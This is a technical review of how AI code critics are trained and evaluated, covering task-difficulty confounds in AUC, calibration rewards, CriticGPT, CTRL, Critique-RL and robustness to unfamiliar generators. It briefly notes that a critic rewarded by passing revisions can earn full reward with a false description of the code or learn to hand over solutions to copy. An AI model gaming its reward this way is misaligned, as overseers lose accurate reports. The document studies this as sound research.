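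### Separating program quality from task difficulty

The original critic's AUC of 0.80 beats chance only because the critic gives task A's programs higher scores. It ranks programs for the same task no better than chance. Within task A, the failing program scores below two of the passing programs and above the other two. Within task B, the passing program scores above two of the failing programs and below the other two.

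A critic could also get an AUC of 0.80 without looking at the programs, by giving a score of 0.8 to every attempt at task A and 0.2 to every attempt at task B. Its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.16, both better than the original critic's.

Pooled AUC, which compares programs from all tasks, is a weighted average:

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUC

Here w is the share of pass–fail pairs in which both programs attempt the same task. In our table, 8 of the 25 pairs do, so the pooled figure is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80. As tasks are added, w soon becomes tiny, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the number of cross-task pairs grows with its square. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) puts w at 0.07% for 500 coding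 tasks with ten attempts each. With only one attempt per task, w is zero, and the pooled figure then measures only the ranking of tasks, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out.

The size of the problem varies. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried to predict, partway through a coding agent's run, whether it would fail. On 80,036 runs, a predictor using only the same model's failure rate on the same task had a much higher pooled AUC than one using the run's first five turns. Iyengar's patch scorer, which evaluated finished work, scored only slightly lower when comparisons were limited to the same task. Campos and colleagues found larger drops for predictors that use a model's stated probabilities or internal activations. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a large drop for a measure of a model's certainty, but on reasoning questions rather than coding tasks.

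| Predictor | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate only (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First five turns of a coding run (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Scorer of finished patches (Iyengar) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities and activations, new programming language (Campos and colleagues) | 0.67–0.81 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Certainty on reasoning questions (*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*) | 0.799 | 0.583 |

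Rates at a threshold have a similar weakness. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that 15 verifier models recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, while their success at rejecting wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. A critic's true positive rate can therefore rise just because the test set got easier.

Pooled figures are still useful for comparing different tasks. For example, a team deciding which of fifty pull requests to read first benefits from knowing which ones are hard. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, choosing tasks by difficulty solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail helped only once the predictor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early predictors they tested had within-task AUCs of only 0.50 to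 0.55.

An evaluation of a critic should report the within-task AUC, the pooled AUC, and the score of a baseline that knows only the task. It should also give the number of tasks used for the within-task AUC, because only tasks with both passing and failing programs count. Studies average the within-task AUC across tasks in different ways. Some weight all tasks equally. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of pass–fail pairs, so a task with five passes and five failures gets a weight of 25, while a task with one pass and nine failures gets a weight of 9.

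### An agent that learned success was rare

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows how these measures can make a trained predictor look better than it is. The experiments used text games and simulated shopping, not code. At every step, a small language model chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara trained it with GRPO, adding a reward based on the Brier score or a variant of it.

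In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, four versions of this training cut the ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts take more steps. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

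Depending on the run, 4.6% to 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always predicting that base rate would have given a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. The trained agents showed some skill on the first three steps of each attempt, where they scored 0.137 to 0.157 and a constant guess would have scored about 0.15 to 0.16.

Training improved the ranking, raising the pooled AUC for those first three steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The within-task AUC did not change reliably, although some comparisons had as few as seven tasks. The agent had apparently learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In a second game, TextWorld, the within-task AUC over the first three steps rose by 0.07, but Hathidara could not establish that the confidence reward caused the increase.

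### Checking a written critique

None of these measures uses the text of a critique. Researchers have four main ways to check that text, and the `open_safe` function from the first section shows how they differ. One critique of the function correctly blamed `startswith`, and another mistakenly warned about paths with two dots. The table adds a third critique that makes both claims.

| Check | Blames `startswith` | Warns about two dots | Makes both claims |
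|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the observed error type | yes | yes | yes |
| Includes the known bug | yes | no | yes |
| Invented problems | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Revised program passes | yes | no | probably |

The easiest check compares the type of error the critique describes with the type in the executor's trace, as Cao and He do with seven categories such as timeouts and import errors. It needs no human raters, but the categories are broad. The trace for `open_safe` would show only that the function opened a file it should have refused, so the mistaken warning would count as a match because it predicts that kind of failure. A trace also records the symptom rather than the cause, and may stop at the first of several faults.

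To test CriticGPT on known bugs, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working answers and describe each one. Raters then judged on a seven-point scale whether a critique had caught the bug, and they agreed with each other more when they could see the description. But the inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average than the mistakes that models typically make, partly because the contractors looked for bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. This check also covers only the known bug, so a critic can do well by listing as many possible faults as it can.

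The rate of invented problems needs its own measure. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones, and they counted trivial complaints separately. The invented-problem rate is also easy to game if it is used alone, since a critic that never objects to anything gets a perfect score. Raters may also mistake an obscure but real fault for an invented one. Running the code on the input the critique names will often show whether the fault is real.

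The most practical check is to give the critique to the generator, let it revise the program, and then rerun the hidden tests. Because a generator may fix its own mistake on a second try, a fair control gives it another attempt after telling it only that the program failed. Researchers should also give the generator critiques of programs that already pass, to see how often bad advice breaks them. A correct critique can still fail this check if the generator is too weak to act on it. A revision can also pass because the critique supplied a complete rewritten solution without explaining anything, and a passing revision may still have faults that the tests don't cover.

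## Training a critic for a fixed generator

A team can train a critic for an existing generator without changing the generator. The generator then keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, which gives the critic a stable target. Any improvement in the final programs has to come from the critic. Cao and He instead update both models together, so their critic learns from the generator's current mistakes.

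The critic needs a training signal that separates good output from bad. Researchers have mainly used three: the test result of the program under review, people's ratings of the critique, and the test result after the generator has revised its program.

### Predicting the test result

The simplest training signal is the label that the executor already provides. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an early critic this way in *CodeRL*, when the models they tested solved fewer than 3% of APPS problems on the first attempt. Their generator wrote programs for the training problems, and the executor sorted these into four classes: those that didn't compile, crashed, failed a test or passed every test. The critic, a smaller language model, learned to predict the class from the task and the program, without writing a critique. They also gave it known correct solutions, which supplied the passing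 examples that the generator rarely produced.

They then used the critic to divide credit within a program. The four classes carry rewards of −1.0, −0.6, −0.3 and +1.0. The method compares each sampled program with a baseline, the program the generator writes when it always picks the likeliest token. If the sample fails a test and the baseline crashes, the relative reward is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training favours the sample even though it is wrong. If the baseline passes, the same sample gets −0.3 − 1.0 = −1.3.

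After each token, the critic estimates the probability of the program's actual outcome, and this probability multiplies the reward. Suppose `open_safe` has a relative reward of −1.3. If the critic assigns 20% to "fails a test" after the call to `abspath` and 90% after the call to `startswith`, the two calls get −0.26 and −1.17, so most of the penalty goes to the faulty call. But these probabilities are invented to show the method at its best. The critic was trained on one label per program, which didn't identify the token at fault, so its token values may just reflect what failing programs tend to have in common.

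Before this stage, the generator solved 2.00% of the APPS test problems on the first attempt. Training lowered that to 1.62% when every token got equal weight, but raised it to 2.20% with the critic. The critic therefore mostly prevented a decline, and the net gain was about ten problems in 5,000. Le and colleagues report an accuracy of over 75% for one such critic, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common each outcome was.

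Researchers have since trained much larger models on test results, and *Aletheia* compares recipes for doing so. Labeling a program takes just one run, but the label checks only the critic's verdict, not its reasoning. A critic that rejected `open_safe` because of the harmless two dots would get the same reward as one that identified `startswith` as the problem.

### Rating critiques with the help of planted bugs

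McAleese and colleagues based the reward on people's ratings of the critiques themselves. They used planted bugs for training as well as for testing. A contractor planted a bug in code from ChatGPT's training data, described the bug, and then ranked four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of the critiques, and the fourth was made from the contractor's description.

The planted bug gave the raters something definite to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse when GPT-4 graded them.

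McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the human rankings. They then used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, to train a GPT-4 model, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. For each program, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for each passage the critique flags. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more.

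Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a human reviewer had caught, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. Part of this gap probably comes from the training data, since the critic learned not to report several kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT did, but many more than human reviewers. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and seldom added any. The edited critiques were more thorough than the ones people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but still more than the ones people wrote alone.

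These ratings show what people think of a critique, which may differ from how much it helps them. In another experiment, contractors saw two programs for a hard competition problem, one passing and one failing, and had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, since they had to sample many programs to find one that passed.

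They also trained classifiers to predict whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model trained only to give verdicts can therefore miss faults that a related model describes correctly.

### Rewarding a successful revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic without human raters. In their method, CTRL, a critique is good if the generator reads it and then writes a program that passes the tests. The generator and critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter open model, and only the critic was trained. The training set had 18,820 programming problems, mostly from competition sites.

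An untrained critic seldom writes a critique that leads to a passing revision, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to reward. Xie and colleagues therefore began by producing good examples, running each program and turning the result into a hint for the model writing the critique.

| Test result | Hint |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | The program is correct, so give brief praise |
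| Fails every test | The program is entirely wrong, so suggest a fresh start |
| Passes some tests | A failing input, with the expected and actual output |
| Crashes | The code and the error it raised |

The model had to use the hint without mentioning it, and Xie and colleagues discarded critiques that revealed it. They then removed the hints and trained the critic to write the same critiques from the task and program alone. For `open_safe`, the hint would be that the function opened `/safedir_old/notes.txt` when it should have refused. The critic would learn to write the critique of `startswith` without seeing that path. This teaches the critic to recognize, from reading the code, faults that the tests found by running it. It may also teach the critic to assert faults more confidently than reading alone can justify.

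The second stage used GRPO with groups of eight critiques of the same program. The generator revised the program once for each critique, and that critique's reward was 1 if the revision passed every test and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues had first tried PPO, which needs a second network to predict how much reward a critique will earn, but the predictions were unstable.

They tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The last two columns below are shares of all problems, so the pass rate equals 7.88% plus the second-to-last column minus the last.

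| Feedback to the generator | Pass rate | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Critique from the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critique after supervised training only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critique after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Five rounds of critique after both stages | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |
| Untrained critique written with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

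After both training stages, the critic raised the pass rate as much from the code alone as the untrained model did when given the test results. But the counts are small, since the generator solved only about 13 of the 165 CodeContests test problems per run before any critique. The untrained critic led it to break three of those correct programs, the supervised critic five, and the fully trained critic between one and two.

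Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. Five rounds raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.7% on MBPP+. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with, raising its pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator, the share of LiveCodeBench programs that ran out of time also rose, from 10.5% to 16.6% after one critique.

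### Why better verdicts did not bring better revisions

Xie and colleagues scored the critic's verdicts with macro F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of programs the critic puts in that class that belong there with the share of the class that the critic finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for passing and failing programs. Supervised training raised macro F1 from 61.19 to 68.55, but the pass rate after one critique stayed at 8.36%. Reinforcement learning then raised the pass rate to 11.76%, while macro F1 rose only to 69.10. Macro F1 alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how much each training stage improved the final programs.

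We can estimate what happened from the separate F1 scores for the two classes. We assume that the scores come from these same programs, 7.88% of which pass. We also assume that the published class labels are swapped, because the scores as labelled are impossible at that pass rate.

| Critic | Macro F1 | Passing programs accepted (estimate) | Failing programs accepted (estimate) | Youden's J (estimate) |
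|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.19 | 66% | 19% | 0.47 |
| Supervised | 68.55 | 37% | 4% | 0.33 |
| Both stages | 69.10 | 63% | 10% | 0.53 |

On this estimate, supervised training made the critic much harsher. It rejected most of the failing programs it had previously accepted, and because 92% of programs fail, this raised macro F1. But it also rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct programs, so its verdicts became worse as measured by Youden's J. The generator revises a program only if the critic rejects it, so each of these mistakes risked breaking a correct program.

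The text of the critiques mattered too. The fully trained critic rejected about as many correct programs as the untrained one, but the generator then broke fewer than a third of them, compared with about two-thirds with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the critic's false alarms less damaging and its correct criticism more useful.

Rewarding a critic when the revised code passes its tests still doesn't require the critique to be true. In one of Xie and colleagues' published examples, the task was to write a function that checks whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number, but the generator wrote one that adds up certain elements of the list. The critique wrongly describes this function as comparing each number's parity with the parity of its position. It correctly judges the code to be incorrect, however, and suggests checking directly whether the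 number at each odd position is odd. A generator could easily pass the tests by following that advice, and the critique would then earn full reward despite its false description.

### A two-state model of repeated revision

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with a simple model in which a program is either right or wrong. After each critique, a right program stays right with probability p_cc, and a wrong one becomes right with probability p_cw. If a share aₙ of programs is right after n revisions, the next share is

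aₙ₊₁ = p_cc × aₙ + p_cw × (1 − aₙ)

In the long run the share stops changing. Setting aₙ₊₁ equal to aₙ gives

long-run accuracy = p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw)

The paper compares a strong critic and a weak one, both starting with a generator that is right 10% of the time. The strong critic has p_cc = 0.9 and p_cw = 0.3, so its long-run accuracy is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. The weak critic has p_cc = 0.7 and p_cw = 0.15, so its long-run accuracy is 0.15/(0.3 + 0.15) = 0.33.

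| Revisions | Strong critic | Weak critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 21% |
| 2 | 52% | 26% |
| 5 | 70% | 32% |
| Long run | 75% | 33% |

The formula does not include the starting accuracy, so a generator that is right half the time would fall towards 33% if it kept following the weak critic. Something similar happened on MBPP+ with GPT-4o as the critic. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate fell from 77.8% before any critique to 77.5% after one round and 74.6% after five.

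Long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio between the repair rate, p_cw, and the breakage rate, 1 − p_cc, so halving the breakage rate raises accuracy as much as doubling the repair rate. On CodeContests, most of the fully trained critic's advantage over the supervised critic came from breaking fewer correct programs. In one round, it broke 11% of correct programs, compared with 38% for the supervised critic, and repaired 5.1% of wrong ones, compared with 3.8%.

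The model assumes that every problem is equally easy to repair, that the probabilities stay the same in every round, and that only the current program's correctness matters. It also assumes that the generator revises in every round, whereas CTRL stops once the critic accepts a program. With CTRL's first-round rates, the formula predicts a pass rate of 22% after five rounds and 32% in the long run, but the measured rate after five rounds was 16.24%. The most likely reason is that the easily repaired programs are repaired first, leaving harder ones for later rounds. Any wrong program that the critic accepts also stays wrong, since it isn't revised again.

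Xie and colleagues used the model in a simulation where a separate judge picks the final program from all the attempts. Strong critiques with a weak judge did better than a strong judge with no critiques. Xie and colleagues chose all the probabilities in the simulation themselves, so it shows that good critiques can make up for a weak judge, but not how often they do.

### Rewarding verdicts as well as revisions

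Rewarding a critic for successful revisions may not teach it to judge answers well. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Critique-RL*, using mathematics problems and a fixed generator. When they rewarded the critic for correct revised answers, it became too cautious and tended to leave wrong answers unchanged. They then tried a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. This made the critic too aggressive, and it led the generator to replace correct answers with wrong ones. In both cases the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

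The remedy is to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns reward only for correct verdicts. In the second, it earns reward for successful revisions, plus a smaller amount for correct verdicts. The table compares this two-stage method with CTRL's reward, using MATH, a set of competition math problems.

| Model | Reward | Correct verdicts | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
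| Qwen2.5-3B | Revision only (CTRL) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verdict, then both | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Revision only (CTRL) | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verdict, then both | 85.2% | 58.4% |

The verdicts improved by about 14 points, but the revised answers improved by only 2.5 and 4.5 points, so more accurate verdicts helped the final answers only a little. *RefCritic* (2025) also found, in a comparison, that adding a reward for successful revision improves revisions. It recommends training verdicts first because this takes less compute.

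In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same order for web pages, but they train the generator along with the critic. The critic judges each of a page's requirements separately, and its verdict reward is Youden's J over those requirements. After 15 training steps, they add a second reward, which is the average improvement across several revisions that follow the same critique. The critic did better with both rewards than with either alone.

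*SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test on code. Its fixed generator is Qwen3-Coder-30B, and its critic started as a 7-billion-parameter model for proving theorems. The critic lists what a program must do, which of these requirements the draft misses, and which edge cases to check.

| System | LiveCodeBench V6 (175 tasks) | BigCodeBench Hard (148 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 36 solved | 51 solved |
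| With untrained critic | 64 | – |
| With supervised critic | 62 | 62 |
| With critic after reinforcement learning | 69 | 63 |

As with CTRL, the critic did no better on LiveCodeBench after supervised training than before any training, while reinforcement learning did improve it. But the training tasks came from earlier versions of that benchmark. BigCodeBench is a fairer test, and there reinforcement learning led to one more solved task. The reward also included a grade from GPT-5.2 and a score for similarity to a stronger model's critiques, so the results don't show how much rewarding successful revisions helped by itself. On BigCodeBench, the full system solved 19 tasks that the generator had failed alone, but the critic's advice led it to fail 7 of the 51 that the generator had solved alone.

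### Advising an agent while it works

A coding agent may take more than a hundred steps to fix a bug and spend most of them on a wrong idea before submitting a patch. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) left the agents unchanged and trained small critics, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to read an agent's work every 5 or 10 steps and advise it on what to do next.

Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics without test results. The critics learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude checked the agent's work for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and then gave a sentence or two of general guidance. For the 4-billion-parameter critic, they added a second stage. The critic wrote ten critiques at a time, a language model picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity, and the critic was trained to favor the best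 over the worst.

They tested six agents on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the best trained critic for each agent.

| Agent | Solved alone | Solved with critic | Submitted a patch alone | Submitted with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 14.8% | 58.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 14.4% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 29.4% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 26.2% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
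| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 37.6% | 36.0% | 83.4% |

The gains of 5.6 to 16.0 points are too large to be due to chance, but they are slightly overstated because Gandhi and colleagues report the better of the two advice intervals for each setting. The critic can also pay for itself by helping an agent finish sooner. With GPT-OSS-20B, the cost per task, including the critic, fell from $0.07 to $0.03.

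GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most from the critic. Without it, the agent often ran out of steps before submitting anything. After step 100 of 150, the critic is instructed to recommend submitting. With the critic, the agent submitted more than twice as many patches, but the share that solved the task fell from 60% to 45%. Much of its gain may have come from finishing on time. That can't explain the results for o3-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, which submitted almost every time without the critic. All six agents failed most tasks on their own. Bad advice could do more harm to an agent that usually succeeds, because it would have more correct work to spoil.

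Here too, the critic was better at judging than at advising. After the first training stage, its error labels agreed well with those of Claude Opus 4.6 (F1 of 0.74). But when another language model graded 132 critiques, it found only 29% of the small critic's guidance both correct and specific, compared with 67% for Opus. Another 53% of the small critic's guidance was broadly right but too vague, and 18% was wrong. The second stage targeted this weakness and raised the share of tasks solved by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the agent.

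Vague advice has the advantage that the agent cannot copy it. With general guidance from Opus, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the tasks. When Opus could also suggest commands and code, this rose to 40.6%, but in 23 of 50 tasks that Gandhi and colleagues examined, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came straight from Opus, compared with 1 of 50 under general guidance. A critic rewarded for passing revisions could also learn to supply code for the agent to copy. Xie and colleagues tell their critic not to give direct solutions, but their reward does not penalise it for doing so.

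## Testing verdicts on unfamiliar code

Researchers usually test a critic on held-out programs, written for problems it did not train on. But if the generator that wrote the training programs also wrote these, they contain the kinds of mistakes the critic learned to recognize. A high score then shows only that the critic can judge that generator's code, and a team may replace the generator within months.

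Suppose a critic trains on many attempts at the `open_safe` task, and nearly all the failing ones compare paths with `startswith`. The critic could reach a high AUC just by giving a low score to any program that contains `startswith`. A stronger generator might write programs that always use `commonpath` and fail only when a symbolic link leads out of the directory. The critic would approve all of these programs, including the vulnerable ones.

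A critic may also fail to tell a nearly correct program from a correct one. If we add a slash so the function checks for `startswith("/safedir/")`, it refuses `/safedir_old/notes.txt` and passes all three tests from the first section. The passing and failing versions differ by one character, so a critic that looks for `startswith` would score them about the same. People can also make a program look better or worse without changing what it does.

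### A separate test for each change

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) measured these effects separately. They collected 4,903 competition problems with about 25 tests each, and dropped any problem whose tests misjudged more than 10% of either the correct or the wrong submissions in a pool with known results. Eight open models then wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

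The programs came in lists of two to five, and exactly one program in each list passed every test. The critic had to pick that program without running any code. Guessing would succeed 32% of the time, since the test sets had equal numbers of lists of each length.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues used GRPO to train the critics on 50,000 lists, starting from models with 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters that already wrote long reasoning before answering. The critic wrote 16 answers for each list, and each answer scored 1 if it named the correct program and 0 otherwise. All the training programs came from the smaller generators, and the wrong ones passed at most half of their tests. The table shows the share of lists from problems outside the training set on which each critic picked the correct program.

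| Test set | Generators | Tests that the wrong programs pass | 1.5B critic | 7B critic | 14B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar code | smaller | up to 50% | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Stronger generators | larger | up to 50% | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Nearly correct code | smaller | 70–90% | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Misleading edits | smaller | up to 50% | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

Stronger generators and misleading edits each lowered the 14B critic's score by about 4 points, while nearly correct code lowered it by 21. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that code critics are largely robust to stronger generators, and see this as a hopeful sign for supervising models more capable than the critic.

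A team that upgrades its generator should probably expect a larger drop than 4 points. The wrong programs from the larger generators still had to fail at least half of their tests, so this test set leaves out nearly correct code. A better generator is likely to write more of that code, so the team's critic would have to judge more nearly correct programs as well as adjust to an unfamiliar generator. The larger generators may also not have been better programmers than the 14B critic, since they lacked its long reasoning.

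The test on nearly correct code uses 3,000 lists that cover only 137 problems, compared with 456 for the familiar set, so part of the 21-point drop may come from the choice of problems. The published margin of 0.7 points is probably also too narrow because the test covers so few problems. Some of the "wrong" programs may be right, since a correct program that fails a few faulty tests would fall in the 70–90% range.

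The lists also make the critic's job easier than it would be in practice, because a critic can find the correct program by ruling out the four bad ones, even if it could not tell that the fifth is correct on its own. Elimination does not work when a generator submits a single patch or five wrong ones.

### How training affects each result

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also removed three parts of the training method to see which mattered. The first was the reasoning trace, the text that the critic writes before its answer. The second was on-policy training, in which the critic learns from answers that its current version has just written. They replaced this with direct preference optimization (DPO), using right and wrong answers collected in advance from several models. The third was learning from negative samples, which here means the critic's own wrong answers. For this test, they replaced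 GRPO, which makes wrong answers less likely, with RAFT, which discards them and trains the critic to imitate the right ones.

| Version of the 14B critic | Familiar code | Stronger generators | Nearly correct code | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, up to 16,384 tokens | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |
| Full method, up to 4,096 tokens | 73.2% | 65.0% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary short reasoning, up to 4,096 tokens | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
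| Answers collected in advance (DPO) | 82.6% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 71.1% |
| Right answers only (RAFT) | 75.6% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 62.0% |

Every part of the method helps on familiar code. On nearly correct code, on-policy training and negative samples changed the score by less than 2 points, while the longer reasoning budget added 12. A team that expects mostly nearly correct code could therefore use DPO, which cost $7.09 per training step, including the collection of answers, compared with $36.99 for the full method. But DPO would score 9 points lower than the full method on code from stronger generators and 13 points lower on misleading edits. A team that compared the two methods only on familiar code would see a 5-point gap and wouldn't learn how much the gap varies with the kind of code.

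The best choice also depends on the critic's size. The 1.5B critic trained with DPO averaged 21% across the four test sets, worse than guessing, while the one trained with the full method averaged 44%. Before training, this model named the correct program only about 1% of the time, so it must usually have failed to give a usable answer. It therefore had to learn from its own attempts. Negative samples added 12 to 13 points to the average at all three sizes. Taking a majority vote over eight answers helped a little but did not make up for leaving out part of the method.

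Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained on easy comparisons from weaker generators so that everything else would be unfamiliar. They advise teams to include in the training data the kinds of code they expect to encounter. That seems sensible, but their experiments don't show how much of the 21-point drop it would recover.

### Why a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to catch

Outside programming, the effect of a stronger generator can be much larger. *Variation in Verification* had each of 15 models judge answers from all 15 in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The weaker generators often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. The stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently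 from it.

A critic can do less to improve a strong generator's output if it accepts a larger share of that generator's wrong answers. Suppose a weak generator is right 40% of the time and a strong one 80%, and the critic accepts 90% of correct answers from both. Out of 100 answers from the weak generator, the critic accepts 36 of the 40 correct ones and 19 of the 60 wrong ones, so 65% of the accepted answers are correct. Out of 100 from the strong generator, it accepts 72 of the 80 correct ones and 17 of the 20 wrong ones, so 81% are correct. The critic therefore raises accuracy by 25 percentage points for the weak generator and about 1 for the strong one.

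Part of the fall from 68% to 17% may come from the threshold for accepting an answer. The models in this study also accepted more of the correct answers from stronger generators, so they may have become more lenient. Iyengar found a similar effect in reward models, and resetting the threshold for each generator removed most of the difference. The critics in *Aletheia* have no threshold because they choose between programs, which may be one reason they lost so little.

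Using a stronger model as the critic does not always make its verdicts more accurate. In *Variation in Verification*, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers to problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, however, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) leveled off at about 65%. Models often judge an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing, which works badly when their own solution is wrong. This happened in 39% of the cases where a model rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

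*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Three models checked their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems step by step, and human annotators checked the same steps. Each model's verdicts consistently matched the annotators' on a larger share of steps than the model had got right. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would match the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right. The result means that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

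### How critics compare on different generators' code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 critics on 5,352 pairs from recent competition problems. In the code generation task, each pair has one program that passes every test and one that fails, and the critic has to pick the one that passes. Each critic saw every pair twice, once in each order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 82.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

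The scores depended heavily on which model had written the programs. The table includes four of the twelve critics in this comparison.

| Critic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs | Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 81.3% | 69.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4% | 77.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
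| Average of twelve critics | 79.5% | 69.4% | 65.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own programs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on its own. All four critics did best on the same generator's programs and worst on those of another, so whether a critic wrote the program explains little here. But each generator has a different set of problems. A problem enters the set only if the generator solved it in some attempts and failed in others, and for a strong generator those tend to be harder problems. The table therefore can't show whether a generator's programs are hard to judge because their mistakes are subtle or because the problems are hard. The benchmark's difficulty labels don't help, because Jiang and colleagues call a pair hard when strong critics get it wrong.

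Special training did little to help a critic judge unfamiliar code. AceCodeRM-32B was trained on 89,000 pairs of programs from GPT-4o, an older generator, but it scored only 57.8% on code generation and 51.5% on code repair. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller general model that reasons before it answers, scored 71.2% and 71.5%. AceCodeRM gives a score without reasoning, so its training data may not be the main reason it did worse. The critics in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better.

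Presentation affected the verdicts too. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some critics' accuracy by up to 14%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable. When critics scored each program separately on a scale of 1 to 5, about half the pairs tied. Removing the comments lowered average accuracy by 1 point.

### Frontier models judging their own errors

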